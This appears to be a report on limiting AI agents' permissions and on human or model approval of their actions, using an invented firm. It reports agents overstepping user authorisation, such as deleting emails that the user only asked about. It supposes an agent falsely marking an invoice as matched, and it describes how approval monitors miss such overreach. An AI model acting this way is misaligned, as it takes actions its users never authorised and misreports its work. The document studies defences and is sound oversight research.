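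An attacker can also mislead the model through text from strangers that the model reads before deciding which permissions a task needs. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), avoids this by predicting the permissions before it sees any project files or tool results. The predicted permissions then limit the whole task, including any work the agent gives to other agents.

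The drawback is that some of the permissions a task requires only become clear after the agent has started. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. Until the agent has read the email, nobody can tell whether it will need to post a message or read other mail. A fixed limit makes the task fail if it excludes a permission the agent turns out to need. Letting the limit change as the agent works avoids this, but it gives the email's author some influence over the agent's permissions, which an attacker could exploit.

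Training may improve a model's choices about access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to divide its access among the agents it delegates to. In one example, three agents examined satellite images, survey data and a legal definition to decide whether a boundary change was justified. The model gave each agent only the tools and files for its part, and they still completed the task. The researchers chose this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often narrower access would hinder agents' work.

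The invented firm would do best to use templates for recurring work and let a model propose permissions for other tasks, within the sponsor's maximum. A person should approve anything wider. The model's mistakes would then give an agent more access than it needs for one run, but never more than the sponsor's maximum.

### Allowed actions, unapproved purposes

Even with exactly the right permissions, an agent may not use them as the clerk intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied how often agents exceed a user's instructions when no access control stops them. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran each with four models in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across configurations, and giving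 the models more time to reason barely changed it.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6 per cent). Defences against prompt injection would therefore miss many cases of overstepping. Every task included a deliberate opportunity to overstep, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

Limiting an agent's permissions to its task would prevent some actions that users didn't request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. It could not have done this if it had permission only to read her mail.

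These limits would not help where the approved task and the unapproved one need the same permission. The reconciliation agent's token lets it mark invoices as matched and read every March invoice. It could use these permissions to do things the clerk did not ask for, such as marking a doubtful invoice as matched to shorten the list of problems, or adding a ranking of which colleagues make the most mistakes.

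*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens limited to particular actions and resources, using one small model and 96 planned runs. The attack success rate was 33 or 58 percentage points lower with these tokens than with broad ones, depending on how the researchers paired the runs. But a fixed list of actions and resources does not record how many times the agent has already acted, so the agent could still repeat an allowed action too often. If a token allows a £500 payment to a supplier, a separate control has to stop the agent from paying twice.

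One response is to bind the token to a declared purpose, so that the accounting system accepts requests only for "reconciling March invoices". But a request to read an invoice looks the same whatever the reason for it, so the system cannot verify the purpose from the request. If the agent supplies the purpose, a misled agent will supply the approved one. The declared purpose would still help an investigator, who could compare it with what the agent did.

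A purpose is more useful when someone can turn it into rules that software can check. For the reconciliation, the accounting system could mark an invoice as matched only if the bank shows a payment of the same amount that hasn't been used for another invoice. PAuth does something similar with its signed values, which works well for payments because the correct amount can be calculated. It can't predict the wording of a report, so it asks the user when a call depends on text that a language model has to interpret. Rules like these wouldn't detect the ranking of colleagues unless somebody had thought to forbid it.

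### Asking a person to approve each action

A person can judge purpose better than a rule can, so it is tempting to have someone approve everything important. Suppose each of the firm's 12,000 daily runs includes ten consequential actions, and each decision takes the 8 seconds that students spent on a permission in the access-review experiment:

12,000 × 10 × 8 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 270 hours a day

The firm would need about 33 people doing only this for eight hours a day, and 8 seconds is barely enough time to open an invoice.

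The approvals might not be much of a safeguard either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier post gave 93 per cent. Reviewers at the European company kept a similar share of permissions, 93.9 per cent, but they were deciding whether someone should keep a permission for months, whereas a user answering a prompt decides whether one action may go ahead now. Most of the commands were probably safe and most of the permissions were probably needed, so neither rate shows how many bad requests people let through.

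Anthropic tested that separately, using a method much like planting false permissions in an access review. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than employees because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. That is less likely to explain the fall during a session, and an employee approving actions all day would see thousands of prompts.

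Frequent prompts also encourage people to grant standing access. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. These rules save time, but each stays in force until someone removes it.

Anthropic uses a second model to approve or block actions, and this model blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making this the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the model missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that staff examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

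In the same test, the model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would block about 480 of the firm's 120,000 consequential actions a day by mistake. A person could check those in a little over an hour at 8 seconds each. However, the rate for the firm's accounting work may be very different from the rate for Anthropic's coding.

People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, although they may often do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent when they didn't. The consultation may not have caused the whole difference, and the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, which real users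 won't always do. Reading all 12,000 plans would still take the firm 200 hours a day, at one minute each.

Asking for approval only when an agent needs wider access would take less time. In Progent's tests, 6 per cent of changes to the rules needed approval. If each of the firm's 120,000 daily actions led to one change, staff would have 7,200 approvals a day, or 16 hours of work at 8 seconds each. The firm should spend more time on the few actions that it cannot easily reverse. If one run in 100 pays a supplier or changes a supplier's bank details, someone could review all 120 decisions a day in four hours, spending two minutes on each with the invoice open.
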